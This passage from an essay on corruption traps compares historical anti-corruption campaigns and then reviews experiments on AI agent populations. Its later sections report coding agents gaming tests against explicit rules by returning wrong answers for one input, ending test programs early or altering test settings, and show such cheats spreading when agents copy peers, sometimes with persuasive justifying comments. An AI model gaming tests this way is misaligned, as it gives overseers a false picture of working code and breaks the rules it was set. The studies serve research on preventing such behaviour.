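People also became less afraid to complain. About two-thirds of corruption complaints were anonymous before 1974, but by 1980 less than a third were. Bris and colleagues think Hong Kong moved from a high-corruption equilibrium to a low one as retaliation became rarer and more people dared to report corruption. In *Corruption by Design*, Manion similarly emphasises people's beliefs about how common corruption was and whether the government would enforce its rules.

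Those expectations of enforcement may simply have been accurate, though, because the ICAC was still enforcing the law. It received 1,924 complaints in 2020, and 153 people were prosecuted that year, according to the ADB/OECD Anti-Corruption Initiative (2021).

The closest thing to a test came when Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997. Many people feared beforehand that enforcement would change, but it did not. Bris and colleagues had found that corruption was normally lower in departments with higher pay. A 10% rise in a department's average salary was followed by about 2% fewer prosecutions and 10% to 18% fewer convictions. This relationship disappeared in the years around the handover and returned once people saw that the ICAC was carrying on as before. A good salary deters bribery only if officials expect to lose it when caught, so the result suggests that they were still weighing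 the risk of being caught more than 20 years after the reform. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the effect of pay, not the overall amount of corruption.

In Hauk and Sáez-Martí's model, a temporary rise in monitoring can move a society permanently to low corruption. A temporary education campaign can reduce corruption too, but only if it is intensive and lasts long enough. If it stops too early, corruption returns to its old level. Their simulations roughly reproduce Hong Kong's experience, but Hong Kong never stopped its campaign, so the match does not show that it could have stopped without corruption returning.

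The gains have also been incomplete. Johnston cites recent research describing a slow decline in enforcement and growing collusion among the business elite. Hong Kong's score on the World Bank's index of corruption control, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5, fell from 1.96 in 2010 to about 1.65 in 2020.

### Georgia's traffic police

The reformers who came to power in Georgia's Rose Revolution of November 2003 inherited a traffic police force that, in their view, stopped cars only to collect bribes. They considered adding honest recruits, but expected the old officers to corrupt them. So in 2004 the government dismissed all 16,000 traffic officers in one day, with two months' pay and an amnesty for past crimes. The World Bank's book *Fighting Corruption in Public Services* reports that no chaos followed, and that many observers thought the roads became safer.

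Hong Kong and Georgia both forgave their corrupt officers, but only Georgia dismissed them. If officers are corrupt because their colleagues are, mass dismissal is the most direct remedy, since it reduces the corrupt share of the force to zero without persuading anyone to change. Georgia lost little by it because the officers had been doing so little useful work, but a government could not dismiss all its doctors or judges, even for a month.

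After the dismissals, an officer in the new patrol police might have an undercover agent as a partner without knowing it. Testers drove at night with a headlight out and offered 20 lari to the officers who stopped them, and the ministry fired those who accepted. The government also opened a 24-hour complaints line, put up cameras, and had drivers pay fines at banks, so that officers no longer handled the money.

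Other reforms in Georgia removed some of the reasons for bribery. The government raised police salaries several times over and cut the number of licences and permits from about 900 to fewer than 200, so businesses had fewer permits to pay bribes for. U4's *How change happens in anti-corruption* adds that Georgia used American and Italian legal expertise to pursue the organised criminal groups that had been driving corruption.

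Kupatadze argues that the government could act freely because the revolution had removed the old elite and made the new leaders popular enough to survive unpopular reforms. Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan also had revolutions, in 2004 and 2005, but their old elites negotiated the transition and kept much of their power.

### Bribes and connections

In April 2006, 2% of Georgians said they had paid a bribe for a service or decision in the previous 12 months, according to CRRC's *Data Collection* (2024), a compilation of polls. By March 2011 the figure rounded to zero. The series starts two years after the dismissals, so it shows that bribery was rare by then, but not how far it had fallen. Comparisons with earlier years rely mainly on Georgia's reputation. Transparency International ranked the country 124th of 133 in 2003 and 51st, on a longer list, in 2012.

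Comparing Georgia with two neighbours that also used to be Soviet republics gives some idea of the change. All the figures are from 2010.

| Survey answer | Georgia | Armenia | Azerbaijan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid a bribe in the past year | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| People like me never have to pay the road police unofficially | 66% | 42% | 12% |
| Connections are very important or essential for a government job | 47% | 72% | 53% |
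| The courts favour some citizens | 47% | 75% | 58% |
| High officials go unpunished for unlawful acts | 33% | 62% | 58% |

Georgia was far ahead of Azerbaijan on bribery but much closer to it on connections and the courts. Two-thirds of Georgians said that connections did not matter at all for getting official papers such as a passport, the second-highest share among 35 countries, after Sweden. Only 7% said the same about getting a government job. The reforms had cleaned up citizens' routine dealings with officials but had done less about favouritism inside government. Kupatadze lists both Georgia and Hong Kong among places that defeated everyday bribery while powerful networks continued to shape markets and laws to their advantage.

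The government's methods were also coercive. It arrested former officials and businessmen on corruption charges and released some in return for large payments to the state. In 2004 the former president's son-in-law went free after his family paid about $15 million. Such deals raised money quickly but let the government decide, with little scrutiny, who could buy their release. The prison population had roughly quadrupled by 2011. In September 2012, videos of guards abusing prisoners caused an outcry, and the ruling party lost an election two weeks later. The World Bank's favourable account draws partly on interviews with senior officials, who had an interest in presenting the reforms well.

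Georgia's reputation for corruption did not return after the change of government. Its Transparency International score, out of 100, was 52 in 2012, rose to 58 in 2018 and fell to 53 by 2024. These scores record the opinions of experts and businesspeople, so they are a poor guide to whether a patrol officer in 2026 would take a 20-lari bribe.

### Italy and Guatemala

Crackdowns in Italy and Guatemala reached much more powerful people, but neither led to lasting clean government.

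In February 1992, prosecutors in Milan had Mario Chiesa arrested for taking a bribe from a cleaning contractor. Chiesa was a Socialist politician who ran a public old people's home. He confessed and named others. Soon businessmen and politicians hurried to confess before somebody else named them, and the investigation, known as "Clean Hands", grew to cover thousands of suspects. By 1994 the parties that had governed Italy for decades had collapsed.

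Each confession made it riskier for everyone else to keep quiet, which led to more confessions. But the confessions exposed bribes already paid, and parliament, not the prosecutors, wrote the laws that affected whether people would keep paying them. While Silvio Berlusconi, himself a defendant in corruption cases, was prime minister, parliament reduced the penalties for false accounting in 2002 and shortened the time limits for prosecuting many crimes in 2005. In 2014, police investigating contracts for the Milan Expo arrested two men who had featured in the scandals of the 1990s.

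Italy also had a different kind of corruption from Georgia. In the 2010 survey, 83% of Italians said people like them never had to pay the road police unofficially. The bribes that brought down the parties passed between contractors and politicians, so replacing the police would not have affected them.

Guatemala brought in outside investigators. The United Nations-backed International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala began work in 2007 and built cases with the country's own prosecutors, because it could not prosecute by itself. In 2015 they exposed a scheme in which importers paid bribes to avoid customs duties. The president, Otto Pérez Molina, resigned and went to jail. His successor, Jimmy Morales, had campaigned as an honest outsider, but the commission investigated his party's campaign funding and members of his family. He refused to renew its mandate, and it closed in September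 2019. In 2021 the attorney general dismissed the head of the anti-corruption unit that had worked with the commission, who then fled the country.

### Tipping point or permanent enforcement

The four campaigns differed more in who could end them than in how boldly they began. Hong Kong's Governor answered to London and did not have to win local elections, but even he gave way when the police rebelled. Georgia's new leaders controlled the police, the prosecutors and parliament. Italy's prosecutors were independent, but politicians could change the law they relied on. Guatemala's commission needed the consent of presidents it might have to investigate.

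The speed at which corruption fell in Hong Kong and Georgia is not evidence of a tipping point, because a strict enough audit would end corruption among the 90 agents just as quickly even if they never reported one another. If there were a tipping point, corruption would also stay low after enforcement returned to its old level, but neither place tried this. Hong Kong's ICAC is still at work, and Georgia followed its mass dismissal with undercover checks and new procedures. Both places raised enforcement sharply and kept it high for years, so they are weak evidence for the theory of the big push.

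Italy and Guatemala don't show whether a tipping point exists either. Enforcement weakened and corruption persisted in both countries, which could mean that neither had reached its tipping point or that neither had one. Italy's rules also became more lenient, so even a clean population might have turned corrupt again.

The rise in signed complaints in Hong Kong is the best evidence that honesty reinforced itself. It probably made the ICAC's work easier, since an investigator can do more with a named witness than with an anonymous letter. If so, permanent enforcement can eventually cost less than the campaign that began it. The ICAC needed more than 100 investigators for the raids on a single police syndicate in 1977, while in 2020 only 90 cases were prosecuted in all of Hong Kong, which had about 7.5 million people.

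## Countries where corruption fell over decades

Most countries with little corruption today reduced it without a campaign like Hong Kong's or Georgia's. In Sweden and the United States the change took decades, and corrupt practices that were ordinary in the nineteenth century had become unusual by the middle of the twentieth. Researchers disagree about whether Sweden changed in one concentrated burst, which matters because Sweden is the main historical example behind the argument for a big push.

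### How Swedish officials made their money

Around 1800, Swedish officials treated their posts much as landowners treated their estates. According to *Myndigheter att lita på* (Rothstein, 2018), one man could hold five or six full-time posts, and officials often paid substitutes to do the work. People who needed a permit or an inspection paid the official a fee, which he kept. To be promoted, a junior official usually had to pay the holder of the higher post to leave it, a practice known as the accord system.

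Officials who had bought their posts had a strong reason to sell them, both to recover the money and to fund their retirement. Kings banned the sales several times but attached no penalties. Rothstein (1998), in *State Building and Capitalism*, explains that an effective ban would have wiped out what officials had invested. In the 1830s and 1840s the state created funds that repaid retiring officials what they had paid for their posts. Their successors had to swear not to charge anyone in turn. The buyout ended the sales without making any official take a loss, but it was slow, and the state went on requiring the oath until 1886.

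### One burst or a long process

Rothstein's 2018 chapter lists 18 sets of reforms in Sweden between 1840 and 1878, including compulsory schooling, regular cash salaries for officials, stricter university degrees, free trade and the end of the nobility's last privileges in government jobs. Hardly any were aimed at corruption. Rothstein calls the 1860s the "big bang" in which modern Sweden was born. He argues that Swedes saw change all around them, so people in corrupt networks came to expect officials and each other to behave differently, and changed their own behaviour.

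This is how a population would cross a tipping point, but Rothstein presents the shift in expectations as a reasonable assumption, and there are no polls of Swedes from 1850 or 1880 to test it. August Strindberg's novel *The Red Room* (1879) provides some indirect evidence, since it mocks officials as conservative and inefficient but does not accuse them of corruption.

*Anti-corruption reform* (Sundell, 2016) examined fees and hiring in more detail and found that reform took much longer. Parliament decided in 1868 that fees belonged to the state, not the official, yet some courts let officials keep them until the 1940s. Politicians had known for decades that the old system invited extortion, but they tolerated it because the state could not collect enough tax to pay its officials properly. They could abolish it only after large pay rises and, eventually, an income tax.

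Sundell measured nepotism by comparing how often officials in the same agency shared a surname with how often officials in different agencies did. Between 1765 and the early nineteenth century, officials in the same agency shared surnames far more often than chance would explain. The excess then shrank gradually. Sundell also emphasises a 1756 rule that promotion should go by length of service, which left less room for favouritism.

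The surname figures are 15 years apart, so a sudden drop between two of them would look much like a steady decline. They also leave out favours to friends and to relatives with different surnames. Still, they track what officials did, which a list of reforms passed by parliament does not.

The proposed date of Sweden's supposed burst of reform has also changed. *Getting to Sweden, part I* (Teorell and Rothstein, 2015) used court cases about official misconduct and stressed the shock of losing Finland to Russia in 1809. The historian Villstrand, in *Goda lagar i ”elak” förvaltning* (2022), sees this as a retreat from the idea of a "big bang", although Rothstein used the term again in 2018.

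| Account | When the change came | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rothstein, 1998 | From the 1850s, above all in the 1870s | Noble privileges, salaries, reorganised agencies |
| Teorell and Rothstein, 2015 | After the defeat of 1809 | Court cases, 1720–1850 |
| Sundell, 2016 | Between 1756 and the 1940s | Promotion rules, surnames, fees |
| Rothstein, 2018 | 1840–1878, above all in the 1860s | 18 sets of reforms |

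It is also unclear how corrupt Sweden was to begin with. Villstrand cites work by Andreas Bågenholm, who found that the civil service around 1820 suffered more from inefficiency than from corruption. If that is right, Sweden may not have been in a high-corruption equilibrium, in which case its history cannot show how to leave one. Rothstein accepts that outright bribes may not have been the worst problem, but he also counts the sale of posts and favouritism in hiring as corruption.

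On balance, the Swedish evidence suggests that corruption fell over a long period, with an unusual number of reforms midway through. Parliament passed many of its reforms within a few decades, but officials' behaviour seems to have changed more slowly.

### Counting scandals in American newspapers

American city governments in the nineteenth century routinely overpaid for work such as street cleaning in return for kickbacks. To trace how this changed, *Corruption and Reform* (Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) searched digitised newspapers for words such as "corrupt" and "fraud". It divided the number of articles or pages containing these words by the number containing "political". One series used the *New York Times*, starting in 1851, and the other used mostly small-town papers, starting in 1815.

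The index was above 0.8 in the 1870s and has stayed around 0.2 since 1930. Most of the fall came between the mid-1870s and 1890 and between 1908 and 1917. In the years between those periods, the index stayed level for more than a decade, at the height of the Progressive movement, which made fighting corruption one of its main aims. Glaeser and Goldin suspect that corruption kept falling in those years while crusading journalists wrote about it more.

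That explanation is plausible, but it shows how much the index depends on how journalists wrote. In 1870 most newspapers were tied to a party and freely insulted its opponents. By 1920 most had dropped their party ties and used calmer language, so the word "corrupt" would have become rarer even if politicians had not changed. The First World War may also have pushed scandals off the front page. The close match between the two series is weaker confirmation than it seems, because small-town papers copied stories from big-city papers.

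The direction of the change is fairly reliable, because it agrees with other histories of the period. But the size of the change is unreliable, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 does not mean that three-quarters of American corruption disappeared.

### How American reform worked

In *Taming Systemic Corruption*, Cuéllar and Stephenson (2022) studied the United States from 1865 to 1941 and describe the decline in corruption as slow, uneven and cumulative. No single burst of reform transformed the country. Government grew a great deal while corruption was falling, which counts against the view that only a smaller state can be clean. Cuéllar and Stephenson credit both prosecutions and broader institutional reforms for the decline.

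US federal hiring changed slowly. The Pendleton Act of 1883 at first required applicants to pass an exam for only about a tenth of federal jobs. Later presidents gradually extended it to more jobs. A president about to leave office had a selfish reason to do this, because it stopped his successor from replacing the people he had appointed.

In the United States, political rivalry partly made up for a lack of honest supervisors. New York's city police were often part of the Tweed Ring, a group of politicians who stole from the city around 1870, so state officials prosecuted the ring instead. Glaeser and Goldin point out that a judge who owed his job to a corrupt Republican organisation would still gladly convict a corrupt Democrat. Persson and colleagues argued that supervision fails where the supervisors are also corrupt, but the American cases suggest that it can work when the supervisor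 gains from the culprit's downfall and has no share in the bribes.

The US federal government had a similar motive to limit corruption in the 1930s, when it took over much of the relief for the poor and unemployed. Glaeser and Goldin summarise research by Wallis, Fishback and Kantor, who argue that local politicians had profited from handing out relief corruptly. Franklin Roosevelt's administration would have gained little from such corruption and suffered most of the political damage, so it put checks in place.

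Sweden reformed its civil service before it became a democracy. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *New Working Paper on Anticorruption Reform in U.S. History* (2020) notes that the United States had long been a democracy when its main reforms began. That makes the United States a closer parallel than Sweden to many developing countries today.

### Ukraine's unfinished reform

Ukraine began building new anti-corruption institutions after protests drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power in February 2014. Since 2016, public bodies have had to make most purchases through ProZorro, an online system where anyone can inspect the bids. An investigative agency, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU), started work in 2015 alongside a specialised prosecutor's office. Many of its cases stalled in the ordinary courts, so in 2019 Ukraine opened a High Anti-Corruption Court, whose judges foreign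 experts had helped to screen.

Ukraine built a separate chain of enforcement from investigator to judge and left most of the old one in place. But parliament could still weaken the new chain by changing the law. On 22 July 2025 it gave the prosecutor general, a political appointee, power over NABU's cases and over the specialised prosecutors, and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law the same day. Thousands of people protested despite the war with Russia. The European Union, which Ukraine relies on for money and hopes to join, also objected. On 31 July parliament voted 331 to 0 to restore the agencies' independence.

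That November, NABU accused a group of taking kickbacks of 10% to 15% from contractors of Energoatom, the state nuclear power company, and said about $100 million had been laundered. The alleged organiser, Timur Mindich, was a former business partner of Zelensky's and had left the country shortly before the searches. Two ministers lost their jobs. Zelensky's chief of staff, Andriy Yermak, resigned after investigators searched his home. In February 2026 investigators detained one of the former ministers, Herman Halushchenko, as he tried to leave the country.

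The Energoatom case suggests that serious corruption persisted near the top of government 11 years after the reforms began, but also that investigators could now pursue it there. In Guatemala, a president under investigation closed the commission investigating his circle, whereas Ukraine's leaders had to back down in nine days, largely because of protesters and foreign lenders. Neither group is a permanent safeguard, since lenders' interests can change and people may not protest every time.

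### How often countries succeed

Large and lasting improvements are rare. In Dædalus, Mungiu-Pippidi counts a country as a success only if most officials and most official acts are free of corruption for at least two or three electoral cycles. On a ten-point version of the World Bank's index of corruption control, only 48 of 209 countries and territories scored above 7. Mungiu-Pippidi names Estonia, Uruguay, Costa Rica, Taiwan, Chile, Slovenia, Botswana and "even Georgia" as recently crossing the threshold, and finds none that did so by following the conditions attached to foreign aid.

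Among 110 developing countries that received European aid between 2002 and 2014, only a few, such as Georgia, Rwanda, Bhutan and Uruguay, rose by more than one point. Ukraine, one of the largest recipients, had disappointing results. Countries that set up anti-corruption agencies or protected whistleblowers improved no more than those that did not. This does not prove that such measures are useless, because governments may adopt them when corruption is getting worse or when donors insist.

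Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index shows a similar pattern. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 42 out of 100, and about two-thirds of countries scored below 50. In the previous edition, only 32 of 180 countries had improved significantly since 2012. Ukraine's score rose from 26 in 2014 to 36 in 2023 and was 36 again in 2025.

### What perception scores miss

Both indices are based mainly on opinion, and a single score for a country does not show whether traffic officers are taking bribes or ministers are taking kickbacks. A successful investigation can also make a country look worse. The Energoatom case exposed corruption that was already going on, so a lower score afterwards would not necessarily mean that more officials were stealing.

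In the years Mungiu-Pippidi studied, the World Bank also rescaled its index each year to keep the world average the same. If corruption had fallen equally in every country, no score would have changed.

A more serious problem for the theory of corruption traps is that experts who have long thought of a country as corrupt may keep rating it that way after its officials have improved. Some of the stability the models were meant to explain may therefore be in experts' beliefs rather than in corruption itself.

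### What case histories can support

Gradual reform can reduce widespread corruption, as it did in the United States, but corruption can also fall quickly, as it did in Hong Kong and Georgia. These cases don't show which approach is more likely to work, because researchers mostly study countries that succeeded. Nobody knows how many countries tried a similar series of reforms and failed.

U4 describes how land reform in South Korea in the 1950s helped create a middle class, whose children went to university and then demanded that the civil service hire on merit. The Philippines made similar policy changes at the same time, with little effect, so South Korea's experience alone isn't enough to recommend land reform as a cure for corruption.

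Even in the countries where corruption fell, too much changed at once to tell which changes reduced it. Sweden reformed its schools, taxes and trade laws in the same decades, while its economy was industrialising. Statistical methods cannot separate the effects of 18 sets of reforms in a single country. A tipping point is also possible even where change was slow, because small reforms can add up.

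Long-run comparisons come closer to testing for lock-in, which means finding different behaviour under the same rules. Uslaner and Rothstein (2012), in *Mass Education, State Building and Equality*, found that countries with more schooling in 1870 tended to have less corruption in 2010. But those countries also differ from the others today in wealth and in how well their courts work, so their officials face different incentives.

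Italy's regions have shared the same national laws and courts for about 150 years, yet in surveys from 2010 and 2013 the best northern regions scored almost as well on corruption as Denmark, while some southern ones scored about the same as Serbia and Romania. Rothstein, writing in Dædalus, concludes that formal national institutions matter less than reformers assume. Lock-in would produce such a gap, but so could southern Italy's greater poverty and stronger organised crime. An official who refuses a bribe in Calabria may face dangers that an official in Trento does not.

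## Experiments on how rule-breaking spreads among AI agents

Experimenters can choose the history of a population of AI agents, which they can't do for Calabria or Trento. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did this with opinions in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, and populations that started out differently often stayed different. Experiments on rule-breaking show that cheating can spread quickly among agents, but they give much weaker evidence that a population gets stuck in it.

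### Populations locked into an opinion

Most of the populations had 50 agents, all running on the same language model. Each agent held one of two opposing views, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' views, and asked which view it supported. The agents had no memory, even of their own earlier answers. De Marzo and colleagues measured these choices for nine models and 100 pairs of views, on topics from gun control to cats versus dogs.

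For almost every model and pair, one formula gave a good fit to the chance that an agent chose the first view:

P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here *m* is the first view's lead, the share of agents holding it minus the share holding the other. The conformity β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and the bias *h* measures how strongly they favour the first view regardless of the majority. Tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1.

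If β is zero, agents choose at random. Where the curve is steepest, each extra percentage point of support for a view raises an agent's chance of choosing it by β percentage points. Two stable states are therefore possible only if β is above 1. Beliefs about corruption would have to meet the same condition to trap a society. Two stable states also require a bias small enough for a majority to outweigh it, which means below about 0.27 when β is 2.

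The table shows what the formula implies for β = 2, with one bias below that limit and one above it.

| Share holding the disfavoured view | Chance that the next agent chooses it, if *h* = 0.1 | Chance that the next agent chooses it, if *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 25% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 40% | 23% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 83% | 69% |
| 90% | 94% | 88% |
| 100% | 97% | 94% |

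With the smaller bias, the tipping point is about 60%. If 55% of agents start with the disfavoured view, it shrinks until almost no agents hold it. If 65% start with it, it grows to about 97% and stays there. With the larger bias, the view shrinks even if every agent starts with it, because agents always choose it at a rate below its current share.

With the smaller bias, adding about 11 agents committed to the favoured view for every 100 ordinary agents would free a population stuck in the disfavoured view. Moving a population from the favoured view to the disfavoured one would take about 28 committed agents per 100 ordinary agents, because they would have to overcome the bias as well as the majority. In both cases, the population would keep its new view even if the committed agents then left.

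These figures come from the equation *M* = tanh[β(*M* + *h*)] + *z*(*s* − *M*). *M* is the first view's lead, counting committed agents, and *z* is the number of committed agents per ordinary agent. *s* is 1 if the committed agents promote the first view and −1 if they promote the other. The population tips when *z* rises enough that its present state no longer solves the equation.

De Marzo and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B. When its agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always ended up supporting the first. The researchers then added 35 agents committed to the second view to a population of 50. The population switched to that view and kept it after the committed agents were gone. When the choice was between renewable energy and its alternative, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect.

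The researchers also changed the number of committed agents step by step, from 30 on one side to none, then to 30 on the other side, and back again. With the same number of committed agents, the population could hold either view, depending on which side had been stronger before. This dependence on the past, called hysteresis, occurred even though the agents had no memory. The only record of the past was the list of views that each agent saw.

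Such traps were common. The share of pairs in the range with two stable states was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Larger models in the same family tended to follow the majority more strongly. Rewording the prompt preserved the S-shape but moved some pairs into or out of the range, so these percentages depend partly on the prompt's wording.

The experiment shows that conformity alone can keep a population of AI agents stuck on one view. But the agents were only stating opinions. They had no rule to break and no authority to abuse, and neither view earned a greater reward. "Misalignment" in the paper's title means only that a population has settled on the view it would normally avoid. An agent that says "dogs" because 49 others did might still refuse to approve unsafe code, no matter how many other agents approved it.

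### Cheating in front of colleagues

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

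Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, the model whose leaders were lenient towards bribers in Baltaji and Varshney's game. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any colleague's work. The experimenters traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When they gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams whose instructions omitted it.

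In later rounds, agents could read their colleagues' code in a shared record. Seeing one accepted cheat made a large difference, but seeing more added little.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, whose agents reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they could see a cheat that had been accepted. Inability to cheat probably doesn't explain this, since the agents had a working example to copy.

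### Rejection and warnings

Rejecting a cheat made agents less likely to copy it but did not stop them, so the system's approval was not their only reason for copying. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

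A cheat in the record can influence agents by suggesting that cheating is permitted and by showing them how to do it. The fall from 96% to 68% is evidence that permission matters. The agents who copied rejected work may have done so because it was the only code they had seen that passed every test. Seeing honest colleagues fail also had an effect on its own. With six honest failures in the record, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

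An operator who publishes each violation as a warning might therefore be teaching other agents how to commit it. Deleting the offending code from the record could avoid this, but the experiments did not test it.

Warnings from honest colleagues worked much better if they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and two messages cut it to 2. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat was unlabelled and the warning was the same. Warnings also had almost no effect when an honest agent put them in the record, above its own code, instead of in the chat.

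Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem, even with an empty record. The rate was 70%, compared with 32% for agents who had seen nothing on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39% if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had seen nothing. Most of the effect seems to have lasted only as long as the conversation. If that holds elsewhere, an operator could remove much of it by starting new agents.

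### Contagion without lock-in

The GPT-4.1 figures can be turned into a simple model of a population. Suppose each agent sees the work of one randomly chosen colleague from the previous round, and the system accepts every cheat. An agent cheats 9% of the time if that colleague was honest and 86% of the time if the colleague cheated. If *x* is the share who cheated last round, the share who cheat in the next is

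0.09(1 − *x*) + 0.86*x* = 0.09 + 0.77*x*.

In a population that starts honest, the cheating rate rises to 9%, then 16%, then 21%. In one where everybody starts out cheating, it falls to 86%, then 75%, then 67%. After ten rounds the rates are 36% and 44%, and both are approaching 39%. Contagion more than quadruples the rate of cheating, but the starting rate makes no lasting difference because each extra percentage point of cheating adds only 0.77 points in the next round. The same calculation gives a final rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 29% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

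Showing each agent more colleagues would increase cheating, but the population would not meet the test for lock-in. If GPT-4.1 agents each saw three colleagues, and seeing two cheat had an effect between that of seeing one and seeing three, about 93% would end up cheating from any starting point.

For a tipping point to exist, agents would have to resist a few cheaters but follow many. De Marzo and colleagues' agents showed this pattern when choosing between views. In the worked example with the smaller bias, raising the disfavoured view's support from 0% to 25% adds only 7 percentage points to an agent's chance of choosing it, while raising it from 50% to 75% adds 43. Among the coding agents, by contrast, the first visible cheat caused most of the increase in cheating.

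The calculation assumes that agents respond the same way in every round, which the experiment behind the GPT-4.1 figures did not test. The networks of 256 agents did run for several rounds, with no labels on the agents' code. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

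Cheating was still rising when the rounds ended, so it is unclear where it would have settled. None of the networks began mostly corrupt, so the results also don't show whether a mostly corrupt population would stay that way. The spread of cheating was not inevitable, since no agent cheated on the networks' second problem, even though the model and the rule were the same.

### When a cheat dies out

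Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tracked cheating along chains of agents. They first trained small models until the models often cheated on programming tests. Another agent then read some of a cheating model's code that had passed the tests before solving its own problems. The next agent read that agent's passing code, and so on for six agents. Only the first agent read the original cheater's code.

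Whether a rare cheat spreads along such a chain depends on how often agents copy it and how much honest work there is to dilute it. Suppose a small share *x* of the passing work is cheating, and each agent reads *k* pieces of it. The agent has a chance of about *kx* of seeing a cheat. If it sees one, it cheats successfully with probability θ. With only honest examples in view, it produces passing work without cheating with probability *u*. The cheating share of the work it passes on is therefore about *kθx*/*u*, so each link multiplies the share by

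*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

A rare cheat becomes more common if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. Suppose agents read five examples and, when one of them is a cheat, copy it 10% of the time. On easy problems, where honest attempts pass 80% of the time, *R* is about 0.6, so cheating would die out. On hard problems, where honest attempts pass 20% of the time, *R* is 2.5, so cheating would spread even though the agents are no more willing to copy it.

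The experiments fit this account. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard problems, cheating grew along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents when the chains started from a cheat that ended the test program early while signalling success. Hu and colleagues estimated *R* at 3.4 when the cheats came with comments justifying them, with a wide plausible range of 1.4 to 6.3, and below 1 without such comments.

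The comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain, probably because agents were more likely to copy cheats that came with a good excuse. The resulting code also led other models to cheat more often. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, cheated in 16% of attempts after reading ten examples from the original cheater and in 87% after reading ten from the sixth agent in the chain. A crude, easily spotted cheat may therefore become more refined and harder to spot as agents copy it.

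Hu and colleagues reversed the growth in cheating by adding honest solutions to the pool the examples came from. They calculated that *R* would fall to 1 once honest solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating persisted at 36%, declined at 53%, and at 69% was gone by the third agent. An operator could do something similar by adding verified work to a shared library.

These chains come closer to lock-in than the networks do. Gemini 3.1 Pro agents never cheated in trials where all their examples were honest, so a chain that started honest should have stayed honest. In the chains that began with a cheater, agents were still cheating several agents after it had gone. But with *R* above 1, even a rare cheat in the honest chain would probably start to spread, so its honesty is too fragile to count as a second stable state. The underlying problem is hard tasks combined with a weak test.

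Cheating can have a tipping point even when *R* is below 1 because, as Hu and colleagues note, it can still grow from a larger starting share. For instance, agents might ignore one cheat among five examples but copy it when they see three. A single cheat would then die out, but a mostly corrupt population would stay corrupt. Estimating *R* from agents who see one cheat cannot reveal this tipping point. Finding it would take trials with two, three and more cheats in view, followed by chains that start on either side of the suspected tipping point.

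### Which agents copy, and which get the work

Resistance to contagion varies among models from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted it, but Hu and colleagues found that two other Anthropic models were more susceptible than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. After ten examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%.

The instructions may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, every agent received an explicit rule against cheating. Hu and colleagues asked agents to solve each task but did not prohibit manipulating the tests. The cheats also differed. Some of Hu and colleagues' examples changed the test program's settings in a file that looked like a normal part of the test setup, and these spread more than those that shut the program down.

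A low cheating rate on the first attempt can also be misleading. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed, Hu and colleagues showed it the error report and let it try again up to eight times, with the same ten examples in view. It then cheated at least once in 25% of these cases. A test limited to the first attempt would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

Cheating can become more common even if no agent copies it. Hu and colleagues gave a coordinating agent the past work and test results of four coders and let it choose one for each task. Several of the models tested as coordinator chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same coder. The coordinators were rewarding a good record of passed tests and did not themselves cheat.

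### Why the size of the group matters

A population's size can also affect which behavior it settles into. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game in which pairs of agents tried to choose the same word. Agents gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and remembered their last five games. The researchers measured how four models responded to every possible memory, then used those responses to simulate populations far too large to run directly.

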